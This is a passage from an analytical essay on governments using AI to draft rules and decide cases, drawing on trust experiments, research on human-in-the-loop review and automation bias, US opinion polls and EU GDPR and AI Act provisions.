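- **Contestability** is whether people can effectively challenge a decision. It is low if the same software also reviews their appeals.

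The researchers recruited 1,201 people through Prolific and excluded three who failed attention checks. The remaining 1,198 each read three short scenarios, about tax returns, welfare applications and bail. In each scenario, either humans did the work, an AI did it with clear benefits, or an AI did it with the same benefits and one of the problems above. After each scenario, participants answered questions about government in general. The paper's overall figure of 49% wanting less government AI is a share of the 3,594 sets of answers these 1,198 people gave.

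| Scenario | Trust in government | Feeling of losing control (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Humans do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI, benefits only | 3.71 | About 4.50 |
| AI, benefits and dependency | Below 3.21 | 5.43 |
| AI, benefits and low contestability | Below 3.21 | 5.36 |
| AI, benefits and low assessability | Below 3.21 | 5.43 |

When participants read only about the benefits, they trusted the government more but also felt less in control. When they read about a problem as well, their trust fell below the level for human officials and the feeling of losing control rose by about 1.2 to 1.3 points. Between 66% and 71% then wanted the state to use less AI. Wuttke and colleagues call this pattern "failure by success". A government introduces AI because it saves time, people like the results, and the government expands its use until the loss of control becomes obvious. The experiment is consistent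 with this account but can't confirm it, because it measured reactions to different texts in one sitting rather than changes over years.

The rise in trust may have more to do with speed than with AI. In the human tax scenario, bored officials make mistakes and refunds arrive late, while the AI version is fast and cheap. No scenario described a fast, well-run human office. The increased feeling of losing control is better evidence of how people react to AI, since it appeared even though the AI office did a better job.

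The scenarios with problems are also quite extreme. They describe disasters that have already happened, and in the tax scenario with low contestability, the office has become a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". Few people would feel in control after reading that. The study also didn't include a comparison with human officials who are just as secretive or impossible to challenge, so the results don't show how much of the damage comes from AI and how much from unaccountable government of any kind. This matters less than it might seem for the accountability argument, because the objection there is that AI drafting makes government unaccountable.

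The tax scenario with low contestability is directly relevant to ministers who sign AI drafts. In it, a human auditor officially has to sign every assessment, but the remaining staff have too many to review, so they approve most of them unread. Participants who read scenarios with low contestability felt almost as little control as those who read about the other two problems. The required signature evidently did little to reassure people who had also read that most assessments were approved unread.

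### From casework to policy

The experiment didn't measure how much control people would feel they had lost if an AI drafted a tax law, but its results give some reason to expect an effect. Participants were asked whether the country was losing control over "the important decisions of government", and reading about routine tax returns was enough to change their answers. Deciding who pays the tax is presumably more important than checking returns for misplaced decimal points.

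In the German experiments on the EU budget and wind turbines, an AI proposal that humans could still amend or reject only slightly reduced people's sense that citizens had influence. This suggests that the effect may be modest when the description is neutral. But nothing went wrong in those descriptions, and people might react much worse if they learned that nobody had properly checked an AI-drafted tax.

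The three problems also look different in drafting. Dependency carries over most directly, since a ministry that loses its experienced drafters may be unable to write a rule itself or judge the AI's version. This is a real risk at the US Department of Transportation, which has lost attorneys. Assessability is more complicated. The tax software in the experiment gave no reasons, whereas a language model can write a preamble full of them, and it is hard to find out whether any official relied on them.

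A policy may be easier or harder to contest than a decision in an individual case. It affects many people, so some of them probably have the money and lawyers to fight it, and newspapers may take an interest. But someone whose tax return the software misreads can appeal and ask the office to apply the law correctly. The farmer with four hectares can't make that appeal, because the office has already applied the law correctly. He has to get the law itself changed, either by persuading a court that the limit is unlawful or by persuading enough voters and politicians to care about smallholders.

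## Whether a human in the loop makes a difference

The usual safeguard for AI drafting is a human in the loop. The case for it consists of four claims:

1. The human can spot errors in the draft.
2. The human has the power to reject it.
3. The human will use that power when it matters.
4. The public values the human's presence.

Human approval only improves policy if officials notice errors in AI drafts, have the time and authority to fix them, and insist on doing so. Suppose officials notice 60% of serious errors, are able to fix 80% of those, and insist on fixing 70% of the ones they can. Their approval then stops only about a third of serious errors (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34), even though each step works more often than not. Public reassurance doesn't depend on these conditions, since people may feel reassured by a reviewer who has never caught a mistake.

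### Spotting errors in a fluent draft

A reviewer can easily find some errors, such as a reference to a study that doesn't exist or two clauses that contradict each other. The five-hectare limit in the fuel-tax example is harder to question, because nothing about the number looks wrong. Omissions, such as a missing exemption, are even harder to notice because nothing in the text points to them. In Stokel-Walker's article, Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, warns that errors in AI drafting aren't always obvious and that the cost to a government can be huge.

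Having a person work with an AI doesn't reliably prevent mistakes. Kamada (2025) notes that researchers expect such pairs to make better decisions in many tasks, but that in some studies they made worse decisions than people without AI. The usual explanation is that people rely on the AI too much or too little. Kamada adds that there is still little research on how much users trust generative AI.

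One well-known experiment did use a language model. In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied 758 BCG consultants, some of whom could use GPT-4. The researchers chose one of the tasks, a business problem, because GPT-4 couldn't do it reliably. On that task, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it, even though they were skilled and free to ignore the model. However, they were using it as a helper, and they might have been more suspicious if they had been reviewing a finished draft.

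GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models make fewer mistakes. But people may find it harder to stay alert when errors are rare. Suppose an old model made ten errors in a draft and an alert reviewer caught eight, so two got through. If a new model makes two errors and a bored reviewer catches one, the law ends up with fewer errors even though the reviewer caught a smaller share of them. Tajima (2026) raises a related concern that AI can improve clinical care but creates new risks when staff rely on it uncritically.

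A fair comparison between AI and human drafting has to account for the mistakes humans make. In Estonia, a flaw in gambling legislation let online casinos avoid tax and cost the state about €2 million a month. Stokel-Walker reports that an AI tool built by a member of the public flagged the problem, and that the prime minister has since encouraged parliament to consider checking bills with AI. A reviewer with such a tool may well catch more errors than one without it.

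A second AI is not a complete substitute for human critics, though. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' suggested changes to proposed US regulations with real public comments. Only 18% to 30% of the models' feedback matched points from the public comments. The models' criticisms were broad and lacked the evidence and personal experience that people brought. Most of the models agreed most with government and industry commenters and least with labour unions, in one case with only 26% of the unions' claims.

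Feedback from a model may still be good despite a low match, since it might include a good point that people missed. But a ministry that uses one model to check another's draft may hear too little from the people most likely to object.

### What 22 hours of checking can find

Experts spent 22 hours checking how Consult had sorted the water review's roughly 50,000 replies, or about 1.6 seconds per reply. They must therefore have checked the themes, a sample of replies, or both.

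Suppose the 22 hours were the experts' total working time and they spent all of it on a random sample of replies. At two minutes to read a reply and check its labels, they could cover 660 replies, or 1.3% of the total. The table shows how likely such a sample is to contain at least one affected reply.

| Problem | Replies affected | Expected number in the sample | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
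| The tool mislabels one reply in ten | 5,000 | 66 | Almost certain |
| It misreads a local issue | 200 | 2.6 | 93% |
| It misses a technical objection | 20 | 0.26 | 23% |
| It misses one person's decisive evidence | 1 | 0.01 | 1.3% |

A sample like this measures common errors well. If it contained 66 mislabelled replies, the experts could be fairly confident that the true error rate was between 8% and 12%. But they would probably miss the technical objection that 20 people had raised. They would have to read nearly 7,000 replies, which would take about 230 hours, to have a 95% chance of seeing even one that raised it, and they would still have to recognise that it mattered.

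A good average can also hide a group for which the tool works badly. Suppose 500 replies were in Welsh and the tool mislabelled half of them. The sample would contain six or seven Welsh replies with about three errors, which are easy to overlook among dozens of others. Spangher and colleagues' own software illustrates the problem. When they trained a model to match comments to the relevant parts of rules, it scored 0.69 out of 1 overall, between 0.73 and 0.81 at four agencies, and below 0.1 at six others. (Those six had very few examples to test it on.)

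An expert who checks the themes can find different errors, such as two themes that overlap or a "river pollution" theme that contains complaints about water bills. But the expert can't tell from the replies filed under a theme which others belong there, or from the list of themes whether one is missing. To find these omissions, someone has to read replies from the full set without looking at the tool's labels, write down the themes, and compare that list with the tool's.

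Neither check will find a reply that never reached the tool. Only about 71% of the comments that Spangher and colleagues collected were usable after processing, because some records were unreachable and some files unreadable. A reviewer who samples from the tool's output won't see the rest.

Rare replies matter because consultations aren't votes. Spangher and colleagues estimate that about 30% of commenters on US rules bring specialised knowledge. When an agency added a provision to a final rule, it took wording directly from 26% of the comments the researchers had matched to that provision. The water review's team read stakeholders' replies in detail, so they would catch an objection from an engineering institute, but not one from a retired engineer writing in her own name. Ruth Fox, director of the Hansard Society, which studies the UK Parliament, told Stokel-Walker that checking themes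 still takes "human eyes and a human brain". Reviewers could use their time better by reading more of the replies that are unusually long, include evidence, or fit none of the themes.

### The power to reject

A minister can refuse to sign a draft, but she may rely on a junior official to review it. If that official can correct the wording but not question an exemption in the draft, the minister will decide whether to sign without knowing about a problem the official has seen.

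Deadlines can also make it hard for an official to use her authority to reject a draft. The US Department of Transportation's target is 30 days from an idea to a complete draft. Suppose a reviewer first sees the text on day 27 and finds that its cost estimate is based on the wrong kind of pipeline. Correcting it would take two weeks, so she can either reject the draft and miss the deadline by eleven days, or approve it with a note that someone should look at the estimate later.

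A ministry can choose its timetable, however, and rules rarely need approval as quickly as a ship's missile defences do. A ministry that wants a real review can schedule it for the first week, when a rejection causes little disruption.

### Do officials defer to the machine?

Automation bias may keep officials from rejecting a draft even when they have the time and authority to do so. In *Public Administration Meets Artificial Intelligence*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc argue that research on AI in government must take such biases seriously. They also tested automation bias in Dutch experiments published in 2023, before language models were common in government offices.

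Participants in these experiments saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with evidence that contradicted it. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. People were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. A second experiment had the same result, but people also followed advice more readily when it predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This effect did not differ significantly between advice from an algorithm and advice from a person.

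A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, also found no automation bias, and this time the ethnic pattern did not appear either. The researchers ran it shortly after the Dutch child benefits scandal, and they suggest that the false accusations against families had made officials more alert to discrimination.

These results suggest that people don't defer to algorithms more than to human experts, which is only partly reassuring because they may defer to both too much. A minister who signs her civil servants' drafts without reading them will presumably do the same with an AI's. The experiments also gave participants the contradictory evidence, whereas an official reviewing a regulation usually has to look for it.

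Officials may also follow AI because it is safer for them. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) describes a worry among ethicists that decision-makers will rely too heavily on an algorithm because they fear being punished for departing from its advice. If an official raises the farm limit from five to ten hectares and the change loses too much revenue, the mistake is hers, but if she leaves it at five and smallholders suffer, she can say that she followed normal procedure. This pressure may be weaker in drafting than in casework, since colleagues expect people to edit drafts, whereas overruling a computer's risk score stands out.

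### What a human presence is worth to the public

Naomi Aoki ran an online experiment in Japan, published in 2021, on whether people trust AI more when they are told that humans are still involved. Her hypothesis concerned AI systems in public services (University of Tokyo Graduate School of Public Policy, 2020). Pickering and colleagues report that the assurance led to a statistically significant increase in trust, which means the increase was unlikely to be due to chance, not that it was large.

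A British study suggests that having a human involved matters much less. *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) reports a conjoint experiment conducted in December 2019 with 2,143 people. Each person compared five pairs of AI systems for processing work visas and five pairs for parking permits, with the systems' features varied at random. In the parking scenario given to some participants, local officials had little discretion over who got a permit, while in the version given to the rest they had a lot, because permits depended on need and caring responsibilities.

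The table shows, in percentage points, how much each change raised or lowered the probability that people chose a system. Brackets mark estimates that aren't significant at the usual 5% level, and a dash means the researchers didn't test the change.

| Change | Visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of the algorithm's decisions are correct, not 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
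| Each application costs £100, not £10 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| Each application costs £1,000, not £10 | −20 | — | — |
| Nobody can appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| Information about the algorithm is unavailable | −3 | −5 | −3 |
| Humans make 25% of the decision, not none | (+1) | (+1) | (+4) |
| Humans make 75% of the decision, not none | +4 | (+3) | (+1) |

Accuracy, cost and the right to appeal all mattered more than how much of the decision humans made. This partly reflects the ranges Horvath and colleagues chose. A system that is 80% accurate makes 20 mistakes in every 100 decisions, while one that is 99% accurate makes one, and few people would ignore that difference. Still, giving humans three-quarters of the visa decision had only about half the effect of allowing appeals.

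Horvath and colleagues also conclude that when officials had a lot of discretion over parking, people preferred to cap the human share at 25%. The evidence is weak, because even the four-point gain at 25% is statistically significant only at the 10% level. If the preference is real, it may be because people fear favouritism when an official can decide whose needs count.

A larger human share also didn't make people noticeably more forgiving of an inaccurate system, which is a little surprising if people expect officials to catch the machine's mistakes. The clearest exception was that when officials had little discretion over parking, a larger human share made people object less to a £100 permit, perhaps because they expected staff to cost money.

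The Japanese and British results can both be right. Aoki tested whether it helps to tell people that humans are involved at all. In the British experiment, every description mentioned an administrator who processes the application, even when the algorithm made 100% of the decision, so Horvath and colleagues only compared more human involvement with less.

The two experiments also measured different attitudes. People can trust a service more because a human is involved and still give the human little weight when they have to choose between services. Pickering and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that people trust AI more when they know humans oversee it, but Horvath and colleagues measured choices and perceived fairness, not trust. The experiments also took place in different countries, so we can't tell from them which of these explanations matters most.

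Human involvement matters much more to some people than to the average respondent. In the visa task, people who preferred to deal with an official in person chose a system 47% of the time when the algorithm made the whole decision and 54% of the time when humans made three-quarters of it. More human involvement didn't increase support among people who preferred to use an app.

Other studies suggest what people value in human involvement. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), one respondent trusted human professionals more because they have "moral and professional obligations about not giving misinformation". *In AI We Trust?* (2019) found that when an AI made the decision, participants trusted it more if people had trained it than if automated methods had. The type of training made no difference when a human made the decision. The researchers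 conclude that having a human somewhere in the process increases trust, but this doesn't show that people would be satisfied if human involvement ended months before the decision.

*Balancing automation and discretion* describes a small experiment in which 43 people used a kiosk to renew an identity card and apply for social housing. The experiment found no significant difference between AI alone, AI with a human supervisor, and a human with AI advice, but with about 14 people in each group, it could have missed quite a large effect. In interviews, however, participants said they wanted human oversight to be meaningful, not symbolic.

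The British findings are hard to apply to AI drafting, since nobody in either experiment was choosing how to make a tax law. A visa decision can be correct or incorrect under the rules, but there is no correct answer to how large a farm a tax should exempt. A ministry can't promise 99% accuracy on a question like that, so people may give human involvement more weight when judging a policy than when judging a permit system.

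### Green's argument that oversight protects bad systems

If a promise of human involvement increases trust, a government can gain that trust without making sure the human does anything useful. Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government, makes a similar argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 policies that call for human oversight. According to Green, the evidence suggests that people can't do the job these policies give them. The policies therefore make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable without fixing them, and they let agencies and the companies that sell the algorithms escape responsibility.

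For example, a ministry might know that its drafting tool often overlooks small farms. Without a human in the loop, it would have to fix the tool or stop using it. With one, it can instead tell parliament that an official reviews every draft. If that official has only an afternoon for each draft and doesn't know about the problem, the ministry keeps using the tool because of a safeguard that doesn't work.

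Green's evidence came largely from officials using algorithmic predictions about individuals, so it may apply less well to policy drafting. Someone reviewing a regulation may have weeks instead of minutes, several colleagues to consult, and the full text to read. That makes useful review more likely, but a ministry that uses AI to save time may be tempted to shorten the review.

A weak check is better than none if its only effect is to catch some errors, but the promise of a check can also persuade parliament to allow a tool it would otherwise have rejected. Suppose a tool would cause 100 serious errors a year, human review would stop 34 of them, and officials working without the tool would make 40. If parliament would have allowed the tool anyway, review prevents 34 serious errors a year. If parliament allowed it only because review was promised, there are 66 serious errors a year instead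 of 40, an increase of 26.

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm in the first place and to show evidence that their proposed form of oversight works. He also wants the public to be able to review and approve that case before the agency goes ahead. He doesn't propose simply removing humans. Human approval could pass this test, but an agency would have to measure how well it works.

A department could start by planting errors in test drafts to see how many its reviewers catch. Suppose it plants 20, and the reviewers find 12 of them along with 9 genuine mistakes. That 60% detection rate suggests that the drafts contained about 15 genuine mistakes, so about 6 remain. The estimate assumes that planted mistakes are as hard to find as real ones. Invented citations are easier to plant than realistic omissions, so the test may overstate the reviewers' detection rate.

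### Elish's argument about blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human closest to an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the human takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. Her examples include pilots and the operators of a nuclear power station.

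In the fuel-tax example, the crumple zone could be a junior official listed as the reviewer. She had three hours to review the regulation, no farm statistics and no authority to delay it. When smallholders protest, the minister announces that she failed to follow procedure. She bears the consequences, while the people who bought the tool and set the deadline carry on as before.

Elish's argument applies less well to the minister, who decided to use AI and could have given the reviewer more time. Voters have long held ministers responsible for work they didn't do themselves. The court that ruled on the cancelled humanities grants also treated ChatGPT's classifications as the government's own, which puts the blame on the institution.

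Naming a responsible person can still be useful, because someone who expects to answer for a draft has a reason to read it. But Fourie and colleagues think accountability is possible only where officials already control the tool and have checked its output. Their condition partly answers Elish, provided that a ministry gives the named official control of the tool before making her responsible for the draft.

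### What a real review needs

A reviewer needs enough time to check the choices in a draft, and a department can estimate how much. If the fuel-tax regulation has 40 clauses and each takes half an hour to check against the evidence, she needs 20 hours. If she has only three hours, she can check six clauses, and she should at least be able to say which ones she checked.

She also needs the right expertise, or access to someone who has it. A tax lawyer can confirm that the five-hectare exemption is valid without knowing how many vegetable growers have four hectares. An agricultural economist might see the problem but miss a drafting error that exempts golf courses.

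Access to the original sources matters just as much, because the AI's summary may leave out the same facts as its draft. Fourie and colleagues recommend treating a model's output as unverified until officials have checked it against those sources. For this regulation, they would include the farm statistics and the consultation replies, among them some that the sorting software did not assign to any theme.

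Comparing alternative drafts can help the reviewer notice choices that are hard to see in a single draft. The reviewer might ask for one version with a limit of three hectares, one with ten and one with no exemption, along with the number of farms that each would affect. Running the same instructions several times may not be enough, because every version could base the exemption on a farm's size when the government might prefer to base it on the farmer's income.

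A record of changes lets other people judge the review later. It should include changes the reviewer considered and rejected, because the reviewer may have examined an unchanged clause closely or not at all. Joanna Bryson, an AI ethicist at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Stokel-Walker that governments need systems they can audit, with someone they can hold accountable for "who did what, when".

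Finally, the reviewer must be free to reject a draft without damaging her career. If a department's reviewers have approved 300 drafts in a row, the drafts may be excellent, or staff may have learned that rejecting one causes trouble. Deliberately putting errors in some drafts would help show which explanation is right.

Refusing an AI's draft also requires another way to produce one, and Fourie and colleagues want institutions to remain able to do the work without a model. If nobody in a department can still write a fuel-tax regulation, a reviewer who rejects the AI's version can only ask it for another one. To prevent this, the department could have its staff write a few regulations each year without AI.

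## Decisions people want reserved for humans

No ministry can give every document 20 hours of expert review, so it has to choose which decisions most need human judgement. Americans have told pollsters a good deal about this, though mostly about casework. Their answers are easy to misread because there are several ways to reserve a decision for humans. A law could keep AI out of the decision, let AI assist while a person decides, or let AI decide as long as anyone affected can ask for a person who can change the result.

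### Patients, defendants and job applicants

In a Johns Hopkins University poll of more than 2,000 US adults in April and May 2026, 79% wanted a right to a human in medical care and 76% wanted one in legal proceedings. Such a right wouldn't ban AI, since a patient could choose not to exercise it. People were firmer about AI deciding court cases, which 81% distrusted it to do. By contrast, 42% trusted it to file taxes, though that is still a minority, and filing one person's return is a much smaller job than setting tax rates. CBS News also found people less comfortable with AI doing their taxes than with more impersonal tasks, such as proofreading.

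In medicine, people seem most reluctant to let AI make decisions that change their treatment. Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare* (2026) reports that 62.9% of 1,000 adults would trust only a human provider to adjust medicines.

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* has the most detailed figures on casework. In July 2026 the university's researchers asked 5,154 US adults about hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on any of these without human supervision. Rutgers' *Report Finds Broad Adoption of AI in New Jersey* had earlier reported a similar share in that state, 7% to 9%.

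In the national survey, between 45% and 54% of respondents wanted no AI at all in each of the five decisions. Only 34% would let AI assist with hiring and 26% with parole, so for at least those two decisions, more people wanted AI kept out than would let it assist. Katherine Ognyanova, a co-author of the survey, describes people as "somewhat comfortable with a role for AI" as long as it doesn't make the final call, which is a generous reading of these results. The sample was not random, but the researchers weighted it to match the population on internet use as well as the usual characteristics.

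### Governing the country

All five Rutgers decisions concern individual applicants. The questions Pew Research Center (2025) asked US adults in June 2025 were closer to policy. They covered how much of a role AI should play in different areas, and about 2,500 people answered for each area.

| Area | Big role | Small role | No role at all | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for financial crimes | 35% | 35% | 13% | 16% |
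| Searching for fraud in benefit claims | 32% | 38% | 15% | 14% |
| Identifying suspects in a crime | 23% | 38% | 22% | 17% |
| Giving people mental health support | 11% | 34% | 36% | 18% |
| Selecting who serves on a jury | 5% | 28% | 47% | 19% |
| Making decisions about how to govern the country | 4% | 23% | 60% | 13% |
| Advising people about their faith in God | 3% | 8% | 73% | 16% |

Respondents rejected a role for AI in governing more often than in any other area on Pew's full list of ten, except religion and judging whether two people could fall in love. Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025) interprets the results as wariness about decisions tied to values, relationships or democracy.

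4% chose a big role, which is further evidence that the Heartland Institute's finding of 41% support for AI policymaking among young voters doesn't reflect general opinion. A "small role" could mean anything from checking a bill's cross-references to proposing a tax rate, so the 23% who chose it don't necessarily accept AI drafting.

Pew surveyed 3,488 adults about AI again in June 2026. The published results don't include the question on governing, though Pew has yet to release the results of some other questions (Pew Research Center, 2026). Over the year, the share who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life went from 50% to 52%, which gives no reason to think people have warmed to AI in government.

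YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 US adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April, and asked a random part of the sample to compare AI with people who write legislation professionally. Twelve per cent thought AI was better at writing laws, 16% thought it was about equal and 47% thought it was worse, while a quarter weren't sure. For judging court cases, 10% thought AI was better and 57% worse. Only 23% trusted AI at least a fair amount to make ethical decisions, and 32% to make unbiased ones. Still, someone who thinks AI drafts laws badly may be happy for officials to use it and fix the result.

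Pew also asked respondents to imagine liking a local candidate's speech and then learning that AI had written it. This would make 71% feel less favourable towards the candidate and 3% more favourable. Voters may expect a speech to express the candidate's personal beliefs, which few would expect of a technical regulation. But the result suggests that people can like a political text and still mind that AI wrote it.

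In autumn 2026, an Associated Press-NORC poll found that about eight in ten US adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* links this to worries that powerful models could escape control and harm people. Someone could have that worry without caring whether a person or an AI drafts parking rules, so the poll is weak evidence of people's views on particular government decisions.

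### Would better AI change people's minds?

People might want humans to decide because AI isn't good enough yet, in which case their objections should fade as it improves. YouGov's figures give this some support. 12% of respondents thought AI was already better than professionals at writing legislation, and 17% expected it to be better in a decade. But 44% expected it to still be worse by then.

Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked Americans how they would want their medical scans read if AI had been proven more accurate than a human. Only 3% would rely on the AI alone, 14% would rely on a human alone, and 81% wanted both. Nearly everyone wanted a human involved, even if the AI was more accurate.

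This doesn't prove that people value human judgement for its own sake. A less accurate second reader can still catch some errors that the first one misses, and respondents may not have believed the claim of better accuracy. But most people will need more than good test results before they accept a decision made without a human.

### Five possible criteria

None of these pollsters asked people for a general principle. Their answers suggest five, though, each of which would explain part of the pattern:

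- Irreversible harm would explain the caution about medicines and lethal force.
- Coercion, meaning the state's power to force or punish people, would explain the results on courts and parole.
- Disputed values would explain why so many people want no AI in governing.
- Individual circumstances would explain why people want humans to judge a job applicant or a prisoner.
- The right to be heard would explain the demand for a human in legal proceedings.

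A criterion that works for casework may not work for general rules. The table rates how strongly each criterion supports reserving five general rules for humans. These ratings are judgement calls, not survey results.

| General rule | Irreversible harm | Coercion | Disputed values | Individual circumstances | Right to be heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income tax bands | Weak | Strong | Strong | Weak | Moderate |
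| Drug funding threshold | Strong | Weak | Strong | Weak | Moderate |
| Speed limit | Strong | Strong | Moderate | Weak | Moderate |
| Benefit cut | Moderate | Weak | Strong | Moderate | Strong |
| Declaration of war | Strong | Strong | Strong | Weak | Moderate |

Irreversible harm is a good reason to reserve a declaration of war for humans, but it ranks other decisions oddly. If a parliament lowers the start of its 40% tax band from £50,000 to £48,000, and the rate below that is 20%, someone earning £60,000 pays £400 more a year. The next parliament can refund that money, but nobody can bring back a pedestrian who died because a speed limit was too high, or a patient who died because a drug cost slightly more than the threshold allowed. By this criterion, human control matters more for speed limits than for income tax, which is probably not the order most voters would choose. A benefit cut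 falls in between, since the state can repay the money but can't undo an eviction.

Reserving coercive decisions for humans would cover too much, because almost every law has some punishment behind it. On some English motorways, for example, software already lowers the speed limit when traffic builds up, and drivers caught on camera ignoring it can be fined. The rule would also miss decisions such as a drug threshold, which doesn't force anyone to do anything but can matter more to a patient than any fine.

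Coercion also poorly describes the decisions people want reserved for humans, because many accept some use of AI in policing. In Pew's survey, 61% wanted AI to have at least a small role in identifying suspects. In Quinnipiac University Poll (2025), Tamilla Triantoro, a professor at the university, observes that Americans object to AI influencing jobs, loans and healthcare but are more open to it in policing. She suggests that they see policing as protecting society. They may also be more open to it because a police officer and a court must still act before a suspect identified by software goes to prison.

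The best reason to reserve general rules for humans is that people disagree about the values behind them. But nearly all rules involve value choices, so applying this test strictly would reserve nearly every law. A government could instead reserve the value choices and let AI do the calculations. For example, a finance minister might ask an AI for tax bands that raise £2 billion, take no more from anyone earning under £30,000, and collect half the money from the top tenth of earners. Many sets of bands would meet these conditions, but they may differ in whether the rest comes from people earning around £40,000 or around £55,000, and the minister needs to see these alternatives to make that choice herself.

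Individual circumstances matter for parole because two prisoners with the same record may have changed in very different ways. But governments deliberately ignore most differences between taxpayers when they set a tax band, so the need to consider individual circumstances is little reason for a human to set it. It is a better reason for humans to handle exceptions, such as a hardship payment for someone who can't pay the rent after a benefit cut.

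The right to be heard also works differently in casework and policy. A parole board can listen to one prisoner, but a finance minister can't listen to 30 million taxpayers, so they are heard through elections, consultations and their representatives. Benefit claimants have a stronger case for a separate hearing, because they are a minority and may know things about the effects of a cut that officials don't. For either kind of decision, the listener needs the power to change the outcome, so a hearing before a clerk who can only read out the computer's answer doesn't count.

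### Where the criteria conflict

The criteria can conflict, for instance over how much freedom to give officials when a case involves both disputed values and individual circumstances. Suppose a parliament decides after a long argument that nobody with savings above €10,000 can receive a benefit. A claimant has €11,000, saved towards an electric wheelchair. Her circumstances are a reason to let an official make an exception. But if officials can make any exception they like, they reopen a dispute that elected representatives had settled, and claimants with sympathetic officials do better than others. A parliament can reduce the conflict by writing some exceptions into the law, but it cannot foresee every exception that will be needed.

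Preventing irreversible harm can also mean acting before anyone has been heard. If a contaminated heart drug were killing two patients a day and a proper hearing for the manufacturer took ten days, 20 patients would die during the wait. It would be better to let software that detects the deaths suspend sales immediately, and to give the manufacturer a hearing and a human decision afterwards.

The same criterion can count against human control. If doctors miss 100 cancers in a set of scans and AI misses 60, reserving the scans for doctors means 40 more missed cancers. Having both read the scans, as most of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted, might bring the total below 60, but the total might also be higher than 60 if doctors too often overrule the AI when it is right.

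Polls can't settle these conflicts because pollsters rarely ask about them. None of the surveys above asked who should set tax bands, drug thresholds or speed limits, or who should decide on a benefit cut. On war, pollsters have asked about attacks. Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025) reports a survey of 4,446 US adults in which 48% said the government should never use AI to determine the target of a strike and 24% said it should allow this. Going to war at all is a bigger decision, and people may assume that politicians will make it. Apart from Quinnipiac's question about scans, the surveys also didn't ask what people would accept to keep a human involved, such as a six-month wait or a higher error rate.

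### What EU law reserves

Two European Union provisions already require human involvement in some automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* connects this right with human dignity, on the grounds that nobody should become a mere object of a machine's decision.

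GDPR.eu's *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* lists three exceptions to the right. An organisation may decide by computer alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights. These protections may include a right to obtain human intervention, according to *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* from Ireland's Data Protection Commission. A government can therefore automate benefit decisions if parliament passes a suitable law. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, but they were still under negotiation when the law firm White & Case published *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The UK has replaced Article 22 with its own provisions, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*.

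Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so organisations may try to avoid it by adding a human who approves everything. The EU's Court of Justice limited this in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. Similarly, having an official who nearly always follows the computer may not be enough to avoid Article 22.

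Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for automation bias, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. The article generally doesn't require a person to approve every result. However, when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

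Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed it, National Law Review reports. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

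Neither provision usually applies to drafting general rules. Article 22 concerns a decision about an identifiable person, while a tax band applies to everyone with a given income. A minister or parliament also still makes the formal decision on an AI-drafted rule, so that decision isn't solely automated. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that authorities use to assess eligibility for public benefits and AI that helps judges interpret the law, but not AI that helps a ministry write it. The Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it wouldn't cover an AI that advises a defence minister on going to war.

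If software alone stops benefits for the claimant with €11,000 in savings, Article 22 may entitle her to have a human check her savings. From December 2027, Article 14 will require that someone be able to oversee software that assesses her eligibility. But neither article helps her challenge the €10,000 limit itself, even if an AI proposed it and a minister signed it without considering it.

EU law protects people roughly according to whether a decision depends on individual circumstances, whether the person has a right to be heard, and whether the decision could cause serious harm. The law doesn't consider whether a decision involves disputed values, although that is the best reason to reserve decisions about general rules for humans. Constitutions partly make up for this by assigning certain decisions to certain people. In the United States, for example, only Congress can declare war. But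 constitutions usually don't specify who or what may write the first draft.

### Should the majority decide what to reserve?

Governments have a good democratic reason to follow the majority. Whether a machine should set a tax band is a dispute about values, and no expert can measure the right answer. If 60% of people want no AI in governing and a government uses it anyway because it expects better policies, the government gives up input legitimacy for results it may not achieve. The people bound by a law also have a fair claim to choose how their representatives make it.

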